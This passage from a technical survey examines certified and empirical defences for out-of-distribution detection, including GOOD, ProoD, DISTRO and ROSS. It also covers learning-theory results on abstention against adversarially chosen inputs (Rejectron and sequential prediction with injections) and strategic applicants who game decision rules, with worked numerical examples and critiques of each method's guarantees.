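\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{confidence}(z+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-\overline{d}_{kl}}} .
$$

For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD guaranteed that no change of up to 2.5 levels could raise the confidence in any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes above 22.7%. With ten classes, the highest confidence can never be below 10%.

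The bounds are useless for a normally trained network because the ranges widen at every layer. GOOD therefore trains the network to produce low bounds on outliers. For CIFAR-10, requiring this for only the easiest 80% of outliers worked best, because the outlier collection contained some images of the known classes, and forcing low confidence on those also lowered confidence on ordinary images.

GOOD works very well when outliers look quite different from ordinary inputs. A network trained on house numbers had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% against CIFAR-10 images in which an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 7.6 levels, and it still classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly. Training on CIFAR-10 was harder, and GOOD's need for a fairly shallow network limited its accuracy there.

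Its successor, ProoD, keeps a normal classifier and adds a small certified network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input is ordinary. It mixes the classifier's probabilities with an even split over the $K$ classes:

$$
p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p_{\text{classifier}}(y \mid x) + \big(1-q(x)\big)\frac{1}{K} .
$$

If $q$ provably stays below 0.2 for every altered version of an image, confidence with ten classes can't exceed $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 28\%$, even if the attacker has complete control over the classifier's output. Because the small network's last layer has only negative weights, $q$ falls towards zero in nearly every direction far from the data. This also prevents the growth in confidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ordinary ReLU networks.

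The table shows Meinke and colleagues' results, in percent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers and house numbers altered by up to 2.5 levels.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unmodified | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GOOD | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy, but the performance it guarantees is barely better than guessing. The attack brought its performance to within a percentage point of that guarantee, so a real attacker can bring ProoD close to guessing. GOOD did better against the attack, at 76.8%, though a cleverer attack might lower that figure.

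Guarantees look even weaker at a fixed threshold. Franco and colleagues found that, at a 5% false alarm rate, ProoD missed 86.5% of attacked images on average across several kinds of outlier, and its proof couldn't rule out a miss rate of 100%.

Franco and colleagues' own system, DISTRO, puts a denoiser, a model that removes noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier to remove part of the attacker's change. With the denoiser, the miss rate under attack fell to 34.6%, and accuracy on ordinary images altered by up to 2 levels rose from 2.7% to 73.3%. With changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was 27.1%. These figures may overstate the system's robustness, because the denoiser uses random noise, which they acknowledge makes standard attacks much less effective.

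They also propose a certificate that works for any classifier. It averages the classifier's output over 10,000 noisy copies of an image. If the average confidence $p$ is above one half, then confidence on altered versions within a certain distance is at most

$$
p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p) ,
$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This exceeds 100% once $p$ is above about 66%, so it says something only about a narrow band of images. Images with $p$ at or below one half get no bound, but the evaluation gives them a confidence of zero, which for an outlier counts as perfect detection. That probably explains why ATOM has a "guaranteed" AUROC of 97.2% on this measure and only 44.7% under an actual attack, although the two figures also limit the attacker in different ways.

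### Median smoothing and ROSS

Median smoothing makes a detector less sensitive to small changes in an input without retraining. The system adds random noise to several copies of the input, scores each copy and uses the median score. Suppose five copies score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the detector flags inputs that score above 0.4. The mean is 0.42, so the single high score would be enough to flag the input. The median is 0.3, and it would exceed the threshold only if at least three copies did.

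This protects less than the median of ten sensors did, because the copies all derive from the same altered input, so one perturbation can shift every score at once. Designers hope that the attacker's carefully calculated change will lose much of its effect when the system adds larger random changes.

ROSS, the detector that Stoica and colleagues published in May 2026, also uses the variation in the scores. Its premise is that scores stay stable under noise for ordinary inputs but not for OOD inputs. To measure the variation, ROSS calculates each score's distance from the median score and takes the median of those distances. In the example, the distances are 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so their median is 0.1.

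ROSS measures how ordinary an input looks, so its scores run in the opposite direction from $s$. Let $M$ be the median over the noisy copies, $\sigma_M$ the typical distance from it, and $S_{95}$ the value that 95% of ordinary inputs exceed. The final score is

$$
\min(S_{95}, M) + \max(0,\, M - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_M}\right) .
$$

In the example, replacing each score $s$ with $1-s$ gives $M = 0.7$ and $\sigma_M = 0.1$. With $S_{95} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the result is $0.5 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.8$. A steadier input with the same median and $\sigma_M = 0.01$ would get 1.7. Inputs whose median is below $S_{95}$ get no bonus, because some very strange images have steady but low scores.

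The bonus only raises scores that are already above $S_{95}$, so an operator who sets the threshold there accepts the same inputs as with the median alone. With one base score on CIFAR-10, ROSS lowered the miss rate on unmodified images from 53.8% to 45.8%, which was possible only because the threshold in that test was above $S_{95}$. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, ROSS and the plain median performed almost identically. Stability alone had an AUROC of 34% and 38% on those two datasets, so OOD images tended to have steadier scores than in-distribution images, contrary to the method's premise.

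Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS in both directions, making ordinary images look unusual ("Ordinary" in the table) and OOD images look ordinary ("OOD"). The table shows AUROC in percent on CIFAR-10 for fDBD, a score based on how close an image is to the boundary between classes. PRO is an earlier method that perturbs each image to lower the model's confidence before scoring it.

| Detector | 2 levels, ordinary | 2 levels, OOD | 4 levels, ordinary | 4 levels, OOD | 8 levels, ordinary | 8 levels, OOD |
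|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 76.2 | 69.5 | 58.9 | 43.5 | 35.5 | 17.9 |
| fDBD with PRO | 82.7 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 | 19.6 |
| fDBD with ROSS | 81.0 | 81.0 | 74.3 | 74.6 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

PRO helps mainly against attacks on ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, it lowered fDBD's AUROC against altered OOD images from 30.4% to 28.4% at 4 levels. ROSS's main advantage is that it is about equally robust to attacks on ordinary and OOD images. At 8 levels, however, ROSS was only a little better than guessing on CIFAR-10 and worse than guessing on CIFAR-100, where its AUROC was between 37% and 45% for every base score.

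The amount of noise sets a trade-off between normal performance and robustness. These are the AUROCs for ROSS on CIFAR-10 with GEN, another base score:

| Noise ($\sigma$) | No attack | 8 levels, ordinary | 8 levels, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 44.8 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 56.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 55.8 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1. Adding more noise doesn't help, because it hides the difference between ordinary and OOD images even when nobody attacks.

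These attacks followed the gradient of the base score for 40 steps and ignored the smoothing, so they were not adaptive. Stoica and colleagues also tried one attack designed for ROSS, with five noisy copies and changes of up to 4 levels, but it did less damage than the standard attack. The adaptive search must have missed changes that would have worked, because an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the standard attack. Stoica and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that the standard attack is strong enough. Attacks that only query the detector didn't reliably work within 8 levels.

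ROSS has no certificate. Gaussian noise limits how far a median can move, but the limit loosens as the total change to the image grows relative to the noise. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 levels makes the total change more than four times the noise level of 0.1, and at that ratio the limit allows practically any score.

The experiments also don't measure how often an attacker could force ROSS to abstain. The published miss rates rise when the attacker alters only ordinary images, which can happen only if the threshold is reset to let 95% of the altered images through. A deployed system would keep its threshold fixed, so its operator needs to know what share of altered ordinary images it would flag.

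ROSS scores 25 copies of each image, but a graphics card can process them together, so the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. The slowdown would be greater on a server whose cards are already fully used.

### How much an option to abstain can add

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that letting a classifier reject altered inputs it can't label correctly, as many researchers have hoped to do, adds less robustness than one might expect. A detector here is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust up to distance $\epsilon$ on an ordinary input $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. The paper shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

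Suppose the classifier receives an altered input $\hat{x}$ at most $\epsilon/2$ from $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier copies its label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input $x'$ that the detector accepts, and copies that label. The search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is close enough. Whatever it finds satisfies

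$$
d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon ,
$$

so the detector, which is robust up to $\epsilon$, must have labelled it correctly. Error-correcting codes work in the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search is far too slow for a real network, so the result is mainly useful for checking claims about detectors. If a detector were 90% robust to changes of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, it would imply a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4 levels, but the best known classifier had reached only about 79%. The implied classifier would be slow, but it would need no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data holds back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does.

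The robustness claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier well beyond the best of the time. Results for the Mahalanobis detector implied a classifier with 81% robustness, when the best had 59%. Another detector was said to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest example of a different digit. Most of these evaluations had used only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already examined ten such detectors and found that many failed even against attackers who didn't know about them.

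The proven results for certified systems closely match the theorem. A certified detector reached 37% at 8 levels, and a certified classifier reached 39% at 4 levels.

Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an altered ordinary input as a success, so a detector can meet it even if an attacker can force it to abstain. A system that must still classify such inputs correctly after alterations of up to $\epsilon$ is a robust classifier at the full distance, so the option to abstain doesn't help it. The theorem doesn't cover altered OOD inputs, which have no correct label to recover. This may be why GOOD and ProoD can offer guarantees for those inputs while losing much less accuracy than certified classifiers do.

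### What a perturbation budget leaves untested

All these results concern small changes to a starting image, but an attacker may not need to change an image at all. A guarantee for one photograph of a chimpanzee covers slightly altered versions of it, but not a different strange photograph that the network already treats as in-distribution. When GOOD was trained on digits, it still assigned high confidence to some handwritten letters that looked just like digits, and a proof about nearby images could not have corrected that. The generated faces that Hu and Pang used and the invented traffic signs in Sehwag and colleagues' experiment also fall outside the budgets.

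The proof doesn't apply to stickers and other patches, which can change a few pixels completely. Researchers measure a patch's size by the area it covers. Tramèr points out that this is not a true distance, because two patches in different places don't add up to one larger patch.

The most important gap in this protection against forced abstention is that an attacker can use an object that really is unusual. A detector that satisfied both conditions perfectly would still flag a traffic cone on a car's bonnet, and would be right to do so. Greater robustness can stop an attacker from using invisible changes to halt a car, but the cone will work as long as the car responds by stopping and waiting for help.

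## What abstention can guarantee against chosen inputs

Another line of theory drops the perturbation budget, so the attacker can submit any input, but allows the system to abstain. Strong guarantees are still possible in this setting, but only under assumptions that many of the systems described so far don't meet.

### The basic model

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that trains a classifier $h$ from some class $C$, such as all linear classifiers, on $n$ labelled inputs from a distribution $P$. An attacker who knows everything about the classifier then takes $n$ fresh inputs from $P$ and replaces as many of them as they like. The learner sees the resulting test set without labels, chooses which inputs to classify, and abstains on the rest.

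The learner has to keep small both the share of the final test set that it answers wrongly and the share of the fresh inputs, before the attacker changes them, on which it would abstain. Nobody could promise few abstentions on the final test set, since an attacker might have replaced all of it with nonsense.

### Rejecting where classifiers disagree

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, searches $C$ for a classifier that agrees with $h$ on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set. When it finds one, it abstains wherever the two disagree and searches again, counting only disagreements on the remaining inputs. It stops when it finds none. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

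Suppose the correct rule labels every number in some interval "yes" and every other number "no". In the training data, several numbers from 3 to 7 are labeled "yes", and the nearest "no" labels are at 1 and 9. Every interval that fits these data starts between 1 and 3 and ends between 7 and 9, so the algorithm abstains in those two gaps if enough test inputs fall there. All of these intervals exclude 50, so the algorithm answers "no" to 50 without abstaining, though an OOD detector would probably flag it.

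If the learner abstains wherever classifiers that fit the training data disagree, it may have to abstain almost everywhere. When the training data contain no "yes", for example, a short interval could lie between any two training points. But the correct interval can lie in only one of these gaps, so answering "no" in every gap with few test inputs can cause only a few errors, and the learner needs to abstain only in gaps with many test inputs.

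The limit on errors holds because the correct rule $f$ belongs to $C$ and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If the system still answered more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set wrongly, $f$ would disagree with $h$ on all those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never abstains on a training input, so if $C$ isn't too rich, it is unlikely to abstain on many fresh inputs from the same distribution.

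### How much data the guarantee needs

The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with 99 features have a VC dimension of 100. With probability at least $1-\delta$, neither the share of errors nor the share of wrongful abstentions exceeds

$$
\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} .
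$$

This is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from the logarithm. If the test inputs came from $P$, the error would shrink much faster, like $d/n$. The table shows the difference for $d = 100$ and $\delta = 1\%$.

| Training inputs | $d/n$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | Full bound $\epsilon^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 53.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 6.5% |

With 10,000 training inputs, the guarantee is useless, because a system that answered by tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time and never abstain. The guarantee starts to be useful with a million. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 53 million labelled inputs and as many unlabelled ones. A better algorithm can't help much, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 100, so the bound is useless for them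 at any realistic sample size.

An operator can get a lower limit on errors by accepting a higher limit on wrongful abstentions, or the reverse. With a million inputs, the proof guarantees either at most 1% errors and 42% wrongful abstentions, or at most 20% errors and 2.1% wrongful abstentions.

The guarantee also applies to the share of wrong answers, so a 6.5% limit still allows 65,000 wrong answers in a million inputs. This constrains a spammer who needs volume, but a fraudster who needs only one false identity accepted can succeed without exceeding the limit.

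### Predicting one input at a time

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of $T$ inputs. Before each round, the attacker decides whether to inject an input of their choice or let nature draw one from $P$. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs were injected. Its total error is

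$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\text{answered wrongly}] + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\text{abstained on an input from } P] .
$$

Abstaining on an injected input is free, so the attacker can inject as many as they like without automatically raising the error.

Without abstention, a learner has no useful guarantee against chosen inputs, even on very simple problems. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for inputs above some unknown cutoff between 0 and 1. The attacker can always pick an input in the middle of the range where the cutoff might still be, so the learner has to guess every time.

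Abstention solves this if the learner is given $P$. The learner tracks the range where the cutoff might lie and the probability that an ordinary input falls in that range. When an input splits the range in two, the learner answers as if the cutoff were in the part where ordinary inputs are more likely to fall. If the answer is wrong, the cutoff is in the other part, so each mistake at least halves the range's probability. Once this probability drops below $1/T$, the learner abstains on everything in the range. In a million rounds, it makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on fewer than one ordinary input on average, whatever the attacker does.

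For richer classes, Goel and colleagues proved a bound of order $d^2 \log T$ and conjectured that $d \log T$ mistakes would be enough. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this in November 2026. They replace the probability of the uncertain range with a weighted sum,

$$
\Theta = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k ,
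$$

where $\rho_k$ is the probability that the classifiers still in the running could label $k$ ordinary inputs in every possible way. The sum starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^d$, never falls below 1, and loses at least a quarter of its value with each mistake. There can therefore be at most $d\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes, while the expected number of wrongful abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$. With $d = 100$ and $\beta = T = 1{,}000{,}000$, that means about 4,800 mistakes and two wrongful abstentions.

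### The price of not knowing what is ordinary

Few operators know $P$ exactly, and Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that not knowing it makes the possible guarantees much weaker. Their attacker divides a million rounds into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000. In each block, the inputs come from a different set of about 1,000 possibilities, only one of which has the label "yes". One block, chosen in secret, contains the ordinary inputs, and the attacker injects the inputs in all the other blocks.

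The learner can't tell which block is the real one. If it abstains, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was ordinary and the abstention counts as an error. If it answers "no", the chance of a mistake is similar, and nothing it learns in one block helps in the next. Either choice adds roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$ expected errors per round, so the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$, or several hundred errors here. A learner that knew the distribution would make at most about 50, because this class has a VC dimension of 1.

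*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when $P$ is unknown, with a combined error of order $T^{3/4}$. Blanchard and colleagues improved this to about $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ wrongful abstentions, for any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1, and showed that no learner can do better in general. Balancing the two gives about $\sqrt{dT}$ of each. For $d = 100$ and a million rounds, that is 10,000, or 1% of the inputs, ignoring constants. As a fraction of the inputs, this is the same rate as $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the earlier model.

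These results assume an attacker who fixes all the injections in advance, but real attackers watch how a system responds and adjust. For linear classifiers with $p$ features, Blanchard and colleagues have a bound against such attackers, but it includes a term of order $p^5\log^5 T$. Ignoring constants, this term is about 16 million for two features and a million rounds, which is more errors than there are rounds. Montasser (2026) has a better bound in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*. For ten features, it allows about 170,000 mistakes and 45,000 wrongful abstentions, again ignoring constants. This guarantee is meaningful, but few operators would accept that many errors.

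### The argument and its premises

The two models support much the same argument:

1. The learner gets enough information about what it is facing, either as unlabelled test inputs or as correct labels after each round.
2. Some classifier in the class labels every input correctly, including the hostile ones.
3. Abstaining on a hostile input costs nothing.
4. Therefore the learner can keep both its mistakes and its wrongful abstentions rare, whatever the attacker submits.

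### Seeing the test inputs first

Goldwasser and colleagues' method needs the unlabelled test inputs because an attacker can keep resending a single input that the classifier gets wrong. Each copy looks normal on its own, so the attack is detectable only from the cluster of copies.

They tried this on a classifier for eight handwritten letters. For each letter, they took one misclassified image and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel in each by at most 4 brightness levels. SelectiveNet, which accepts or rejects each image without using the rest of the test set, had a reported error rate of 77%. A much simplified version of their method trains a second classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, and abstains on those it identifies as test inputs. With a suitable threshold, this version made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters. However, thousands of near-identical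 images are easy to detect, and an attack using more than eight starting images would have been a harder test.

A moderation service can collect a day's uploads and check them together. It can also recheck images it has already classified and block them later. A car has to decide immediately whether to brake, so it can't wait to collect a million road scenes first.

The sequential model does not require the batch, but it does require correct labels, and when a system abstains it often never learns the correct label. Blanchard and colleagues show that a learner that sees labels only when it answers can still get essentially the same guarantee, provided the injections are fixed in advance. The learner still needs prompt feedback on its mistakes, which a lender does not get because it has to wait for borrowers to default.

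Rejectron is also computationally demanding, because it repeatedly has to find the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors on an artificial dataset, which is intractable even for some very simple classes. Discarding a whole suspicious test set is no easier than judging each input. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient method for discarding whole test sets can be converted into one that rejects individual inputs. For linear classifiers and arbitrary training data, an efficient method of either kind would also solve what they describe as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. Efficient methods exist if the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, or if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs it makes up.

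If a system may discard the whole test set whenever it differs from the training data, an attacker can stop the service for everyone by changing part of the set. Converting the system to reject individual inputs limits this damage.

### A correct classifier in the class

Goel and colleagues' sequential models assume a clean-label attack, in which the injected inputs are strange but correctly labelled. This assumption fits a spam filter, since every message either is spam or isn't, but it fails for a teapot, which no cat-or-dog classifier can label correctly. Many of the OOD inputs in this literature similarly have no correct label available.

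The guarantee weakens quickly when the premise is slightly false. Suppose the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of both the training and the test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee that errors and wrongful abstentions both stay below

$$
\sqrt{\eta/8} .
$$

If $\eta$ is 2%, this is 5%, and more data won't lower it.

*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrected some inaccuracies in the proofs by Goel and colleagues and extended the sequential model to noisy labels. The attacker still controls only the inputs, but some labels are now flipped at random. In the cutoff problem, a "yes" at 0.4 no longer proves that the cutoff is below 0.4, so the learner needs several labels before it can safely narrow the range. Heinzler proved guarantees for cutoffs on an interval,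 the simplest interesting case, and described the obstacles to extending them beyond it.

Montasser went further in November 2026 by letting the attacker choose the labels too. The learner uses pairs of rules that enclose a classifier from below and above. It answers where the two rules agree and abstains where they differ, so an enclosing pair never makes a mistake that the enclosed classifier would have avoided. This works for linear classifiers and some simple neural networks. Over $T$ rounds, wrongful abstentions and mistakes beyond those of the best classifier both grow like $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million rounds, ignoring other factors.

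This guarantee is limited because it is relative to the best classifier's mistakes. If an attacker injects 100,000 inputs with random labels, the best classifier gets about half of them wrong, and the learner may make those 50,000 mistakes as well.

### Free abstention on hostile inputs

For some systems, abstaining on an attacker's input does no harm. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. If it doesn't guess, it waits and runs at the normal speed. An attacker who makes it abstain gains nothing, and only the attacker's own program misses the speed-up.

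The premise is much less plausible when a person has to review the abstentions, and it fails completely when the attacker has altered somebody else's input. In the model by Goldwasser and colleagues, an input that the attacker substitutes for an honest customer's counts as hostile, so abstaining on it counts as a success. Tramèr's definition of a robust detector has the same gap. These theorems therefore mostly do not cover forced abstention.

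They do rule out one form of it. For any test set,

$$
\text{share rejected} \le \text{share of fresh inputs rejected} + \text{share replaced} .
$$

If the attacker replaces 5% of a million inputs and the bound on wrongful abstentions is 6.5%, the system abstains on at most 11.5% of the inputs. This rules out attacks like the poisoning of SpamBayes, in which a few strange inputs made the filter abstain on most of the honest ones. The sequential bounds give similar protection, because their limit on wrongful abstentions doesn't depend on how many inputs the attacker injects.

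But an operator can't check this limit directly. As Heinzler points out, the learner never observes which inputs were hostile, so it can't calculate how many of its abstentions were wrongful.

### Accuracy against robustness

Other theorems again concern altered inputs, and describe what happens when a classifier abstains more. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) consider a classifier with fixed boundaries between two classes and a region where it abstains. They count an unaltered input as an error if the classifier misclassifies it or abstains, but an altered input only if the classifier misclassifies it. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had introduced much the same definitions in *Playing it Safe*.

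Al Makdah and colleagues prove that widening the abstention region always raises the error on unaltered inputs and lowers the error under attack, wherever the region lies. They prove this by considering only the added area. Suppose it contains 30 of 1,000 unaltered inputs, 27 of which the classifier had answered correctly, and 40 of 100 altered inputs, 35 of which it had answered wrongly. The classifier now abstains on all of them, which counts as an error only for the unaltered inputs. Its error on unaltered inputs therefore rises by 2.7 percentage points, and its error under attack falls by 35 points.

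Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that a classifier can gain robustness through abstention only at the expense of its normal performance. Their theorem supports a weaker claim, because it compares an abstention region only with a larger one that contains it. Moving a badly placed region could improve both robustness and normal performance. Laidlaw and Feizi trained a classifier and its abstention region together, and improved both compared with a robust classifier that abstains near its decision boundary.

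The result also holds only if abstention under attack doesn't count as an error. If the operator needs an answer, the five altered inputs that the classifier used to get right become failures, and the other 35 remain failures. Widening the region then makes the system worse in both respects.

Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest method makes it harder for an attacker to cause wrong answers but easier to force abstentions. It abstains on any input within a distance $\gamma$ of the boundary between classes. If an attacker can move inputs by 8 brightness levels and $\gamma$ is 3, the attacker can cause a wrong answer only on correctly classified inputs that start within 5 levels of the boundary, compared with 8 without abstention. But the attacker can force an abstention on any input that starts within 11 levels of the boundary.

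### Applicants who game the rule

Some applicants for a loan or a job misrepresent themselves to get accepted, whereas the attackers in the models so far want the system to fail. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, model the application process as a game in which the decision-maker announces a classifier and an abstention rule, and each applicant then decides whether to misrepresent themselves. An accepted applicant gains 1, minus the cost of any misrepresentation. The decision-maker loses up to 1 for a wrong decision and $c$ for an abstention.

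Their main theorem is that the best abstention rule never leaves the decision-maker worse off than having no rule, for any classifier, any mix of applicants and any $c$. This follows almost immediately, since "never abstain" is one of the available rules. The theorem doesn't cover badly chosen rules, which can easily do harm.

In their worked example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Suppose misrepresentation is hard enough that nobody will shift their score by more than 1, and that $c = 0.3$. Without abstention, every applicant between −1 and 0 claims a score of 0 and gets in. They make up a quarter of all applicants, so the average loss is 0.25.

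The best rule is to abstain on scores between −1 and 1. An unqualified applicant would have to claim a score of 1, which is too expensive, so none of them lies. The decision-maker abstains on the quarter between −1 and 0, and the loss falls to 0.075. If $c$ were 0.4, abstaining on every score between −2 and 2 would give a loss of 0.30, which is worse than never abstaining.

Under the best rule, qualified applicants with scores between 0 and 1, who used to be accepted when they reported honestly, have to claim a score of 1. The total amount of misrepresentation is unchanged, but all of it now comes from qualified applicants. Alkarmi and colleagues measure only misrepresentation by unqualified applicants, so the amount they report falls to zero.

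Even by that measure, abstention can make things worse when lying is easy. If applicants will shift their scores by up to 3 and $c$ is below 0.5, the best rule raises the average misrepresentation by unqualified applicants from 0.5 to 0.625, because those who still find lying worthwhile have to exaggerate more. If lying is even easier, so that everyone can reach the top score, abstention gives the decision-maker no benefit.

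The model rests on several strong assumptions. The decision-maker knows how scores are distributed and what applicants give up to lie, and commits to a public rule. Applicants can't improve their real qualifications, and each abstention causes the same loss however many there are. Applicants gain nothing from an abstention, which excludes a saboteur who wants to stop the service. The theorem protects only the decision-maker. The lender in Mirage would also be no worse off with an option to abstain, since it uses that option to turn people away.
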